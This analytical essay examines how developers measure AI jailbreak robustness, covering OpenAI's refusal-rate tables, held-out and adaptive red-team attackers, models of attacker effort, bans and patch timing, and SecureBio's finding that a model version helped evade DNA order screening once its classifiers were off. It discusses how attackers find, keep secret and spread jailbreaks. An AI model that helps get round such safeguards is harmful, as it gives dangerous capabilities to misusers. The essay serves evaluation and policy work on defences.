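OpenAI's headline claim is that "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors." Part of the evidence comes from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had language models write the prompts to break earlier GPT models. It then ran the prompts on each model without the filters it uses in its products, and counted how often the model refused to give unsafe help.

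Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, a model whose prompts OpenAI had not used to train Astra. The last column of the table gives the lowest refusal rate Astra could have had on that half, assuming it refused every prompt in the other half.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lowest possible rate on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
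| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Even these lowest possible rates are high, so Astra learned more than how to recognise the attackers it trained against. It may still be weaker against a held-out attacker that works very differently.

The gap between the two models is harder to interpret. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10% of all jailbreaks, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from prompts that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to score low for this reason. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement in robustness, though it doesn't show by how much.

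Elsewhere, OpenAI summarized the cybersecurity result as 91.5% for Astra "compared to 59% from GPT‑5.6 Sol". Someone reading only that sentence could easily take it for a neutral comparison.

A second test gives better support. OpenAI ran attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach to its answers. OpenAI had not used these attackers in Astra's training, and they differed a lot from the ones it had used. Astra again did better than its predecessors. Because the attackers adapt to each model, this result depends less on old prompts that happened to suit an older model.

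The conversation test also takes repeated attempts into account, because the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of them.

OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust than earlier models therefore seems well supported. That doesn't show how well Astra would resist a capable attacker, since a much-improved model can still give an attacker many chances to succeed. In the fixed test, the unfiltered model gave unsafe help on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts.

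### From the listed attacks to all attacks

Developers and benchmark builders often want to conclude more than their tests show. Maple and colleagues, for instance, describe a resilient system as one that seldom produces unacceptable content "even in response to emerging jailbreaks". But their MLCommons benchmark tests only known types of jailbreak, so it can't establish resilience in that sense.

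Some simple arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that the listed attacks make up a share *c* of all attempts and succeed at rate *a*, while every other attack succeeds at an unknown average rate *u*. The overall success rate is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*u*

If the listed attacks account for 70% of attempts and succeed 2% of the time, they contribute 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other 30% of attempts could add between 0 and 30 points, so the overall rate is between 1.4% and 31.4%.

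More testing of the listed attacks barely narrows this range. Even if *a* fell to zero, the upper end would only drop to 30%. To narrow the range much, the developer has to learn something about *u* or show that the listed attacks cover more of what people try.

The share *c* may also change once a defence works. Suppose *u* is 20%, which makes the overall rate 1.4% + 6% = 7.4%. Attackers then notice that the listed attacks usually fail and switch to others, so the listed attacks fall from 70% of attempts to 20%. The overall rate rises to 0.4% + 16% = 16.4%, although no attack has become stronger. A developer who used the old shares would underestimate the rate by more than half.

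### Why an attacker's choice matters more than the average

An average describes what happens across a crowd of people who try various things. It is useful for estimating how many casual attempts succeed, but a determined attacker doesn't have to attack at random. Someone who knows that one group of attacks works better will use that group, so the success rate to worry about is

max(*a*, *u*)

If *a* is 2%, such an attacker's success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, because the standard test establishes only a minimum.

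Even max(*a*, *u*) is too optimistic, because *u* is an average over the unlisted attacks. Suppose one of 100 unlisted attacks always works and the other 99 never do. If people use them equally often, *u* is 1% and, with the earlier figures, the overall success rate is 1.7%, but an attacker who knows the working attack will succeed every time.

That attacker still has to find the attack that works. Someone trying the 100 attacks in random order would need about 50 tries on average, while someone who had read about the right one on a forum would need one. The same weakness can therefore be a minor problem or a serious one, depending on how hard it is to find and whether the person who finds it tells anyone.

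Attackers can also choose between models. Timm and colleagues point out that people refused by one model could try another, and that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. If a rival's weaker safeguards protect the same abilities, a developer can truthfully claim to have made its own model hard to misuse while the overall risk hardly changes. This argument is weaker for a model that can do things its rivals can't. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability, so an attacker who switched to a less capable model might lose much of what made the attack worthwhile.

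### Known attacks failed and new ones worked

OpenAI's tests of Astra's complete system, with its filters switched on, suggest that *a* and *u* really do differ. The testers first replayed jailbreaks from earlier periods. None of the previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks led to a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop software exploits. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed.

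The team then searched automatically for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added defences against these and continued testing. A report that covered only the known attacks and their variations would have shown no successful exploits.

One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU. This counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. The figure for GPT-5.6 was higher, but OpenAI counted only part of the work for Astra and says its attackers had become more efficient, so the totals don't show which model was tested more thoroughly.

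An outsider would probably find the same jailbreaks less easily than these searches suggest. Much of the internal testing used Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, neither of which ordinary users can see. Four private firms also attacked the system and were told which safeguard had blocked their attacks. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but this doesn't rule out less severe ones.

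OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning. Its stated aim is to make finding one require "considerable time and effort". This goal is more believable than complete resistance, but a success rate on a fixed list of attacks can't show whether a developer has met it.

### Building a safety case around effort

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one in which an imaginary developer hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer puts this estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers the extra effort would discourage or stop, and keeps updating the result after release.

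The developer can therefore accept that unlisted attacks exist. The developer has to show only that finding and using a working attack is hard enough to keep the expected harm low, not that *u* is zero. But the conclusion depends heavily on assumptions about attackers, such as how many there are and how soon they give up.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also treats a test result as only one part of a safety argument. In its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, it asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, plan further assessment after release, and justify the conclusion.

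#### Bans and repeated answers

OpenAI makes a similar argument about biological weapons. It is less worried about a single dangerous answer getting past its safeguards because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It argues that refusals, blocks and bans would obstruct this enough to stop most people.

A small model shows when this would work. Suppose that each attempt gets a useful answer with probability *s*, gets the account banned with probability *b*, and otherwise achieves nothing. An attacker who needs *m* useful answers gets them all from one account with probability

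(*s* / (*s* + *b*))^*m*

If *s* is 10% and *b* is 2%, the chance of getting one useful answer before a ban is 83%, and the chance of getting ten is about 16%. Raising *b* to 10% cuts the chance of getting ten to 0.1%, even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

However, bans are much less effective if the attacker can open a new account and continue from the last useful answer. The attacker then loses *m* × *b* / *s* accounts on average, which is two in the first case and ten in the second. A safety case that relies on bans therefore also needs evidence that new accounts are hard to get or that the developer can recognise a returning attacker.

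The argument is weaker for harms that need only one good answer. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit may be enough, and an attacker can spread harmless-looking steps over several accounts and products. OpenAI includes both in its threat model. It prioritises attacks that work widely, but also tracks narrow ones that enable an important step towards severe harm.

#### Discovery and repair

Time matters too. Suppose that an attacker takes *D* days to find a jailbreak and the developer blocks it *R* days later, after which the attacker starts again. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for a share

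*R* / (*D* + *R*)

of the time. If finding one takes 30 days and blocking it takes seven, the share is 19%. Blocking it within a day reduces the share to 3%. A developer could get the same improvement by making jailbreaks about seven times slower to find, which is probably much harder.

This only works if the developer notices the jailbreak, and attackers have good reason to keep an effective one secret. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on risky topics and a slower model to judge them, and it asks outside testers to submit their successful attacks. The most direct way to measure *R* would be an unannounced test in which a trusted team uses a new jailbreak and records how long it goes unnoticed.

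Bounties give some evidence about *D*. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions without triggering moderation. If nobody claims such a prize, the jailbreak may be hard to find. But someone who expects a one in ten chance of winning has reason to spend only about $2,500 worth of effort, while a state or a terrorist group might spend far more. The bounty also covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so an unclaimed prize would show little about ChatGPT or other ways of using the model.

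Outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's safety case for Astra. The published account of its safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. OpenAI shared its detailed biological threat scenarios with selected outside parties, but readers of the card can't tell how much attacker effort OpenAI considered sufficient or how it arrived at that figure.

### When one safeguard hides the failure of another

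A test of the complete system can miss a serious fault in one of its parts. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, found such a fault in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but the advice could still have applied to harmful sequences.

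With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request throughout the assessment, so a test of the complete system would have shown a perfect score both before and after the fault appeared.

Suppose a jailbreak gets past the classifiers once in every 100 attempts and the two safeguards fail independently. If the model refuses 90% of the requests that reach it, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If it refuses 2.1%, nearly one in 100 succeeds. An attempt is about ten times as likely to succeed in the second case, although the system scores the same on plain requests. An attack that defeated both safeguards at once would make the combined protection weaker than this calculation suggests.

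SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The new model refused every request even without the classifiers. Outside testing led to a quick repair here, but this happened before release and with OpenAI's cooperation, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a secret jailbreak.

The episode also shows why a claim about one model doesn't automatically apply to the next. In September, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most robust leading model. Two months later it reported declines in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol, and changed when both refuse high-risk requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary on the system card, concludes that this change partly made up for the decline.

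A safety claim also depends on who is using the model. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need these exploits to show that a weakness in software is real. A jailbreak test of the ordinary version doesn't measure what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak Blue account.

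### Claude Fable 5 and the severity of a jailbreak

Success rates also don't measure how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak.

Broad tests cannot settle how serious a particular attack method is. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a red team's tests of four families of automated attack against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A test of that size gives a good estimate of how often known kinds of attack work. But a method that worked on only five of those requests would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall success rate, even if those five were the most dangerous in the set.

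FAR.AI's test in July could not settle the matter either, because it counted only universal jailbreaks.

In Anthropic's draft severity framework, a narrow jailbreak would score low on breadth but could still score high on capability gained, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Regulators who looked only at breadth might therefore ignore a serious problem. If they treated any successful jailbreak as sufficient grounds for action, they might shut down a model over something an attacker could have found in a textbook.

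OpenAI rates severity in two steps. Testers first measure how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, which OpenAI calls "coverage gain". If there is a gain, they measure how much of its ability the model keeps, because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. For cybersecurity, they use a small part of ExploitBench to screen the jailbreak and then run the full benchmark.

The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking based on success rates.

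| | Forbidden requests unlocked | Hard exploit tasks solved under the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 90% | 1% |
| Jailbreak B | 5% | 60% |

Jailbreak A has a much higher success rate, but it leaves the model nearly useless for hard exploits. B is much more dangerous to a company whose software falls within the 5% that it unlocks. Multiplying the two columns gives 0.9% for A and 3% for B, but the difference in danger is even larger when an attacker needs only one exploit.

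Severity ratings depend partly on a judgment of what the attacker could have done without the model, and the developer has an interest in a low rating. Discoverability is especially hard to judge because the people who found the jailbreak already know how it works. Asking several teams to look for it independently, with only a general description of the result, would give a better estimate.

### What the law leaves to developers

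Neither the European Union nor California gives developers a list of jailbreaks to test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing with state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

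California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of those risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law leaves the choice of jailbreak tests to the developers.

This flexibility is mostly sensible. A list of attacks written into law would soon be out of date, and developers would have a strong reason to train their models against exactly those attacks. But the flexibility also lets a developer run a handful of attacks from 2023 and call the result adversarial testing. In the EU, the words "state of the art" give the Commission grounds to object, although it would have to decide which newer attacks a competent developer should have tried.

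SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer describes a result when it writes "the model refused 91.5% of our cybersecurity jailbreaks, without product filters," but it makes a prediction about attackers it has not encountered when it writes "the model is secure against jailbreaks."

Regulators could make safety claims easier to judge, without requiring specific attacks, by asking developers to report the attack mechanisms they tested, how many attempts and what access each attacker had, separate results for held-out attacks, and the exact version of the model and its safeguards. Most of this information would give attackers little help, and developers could share the sensitive parts only with the regulator.
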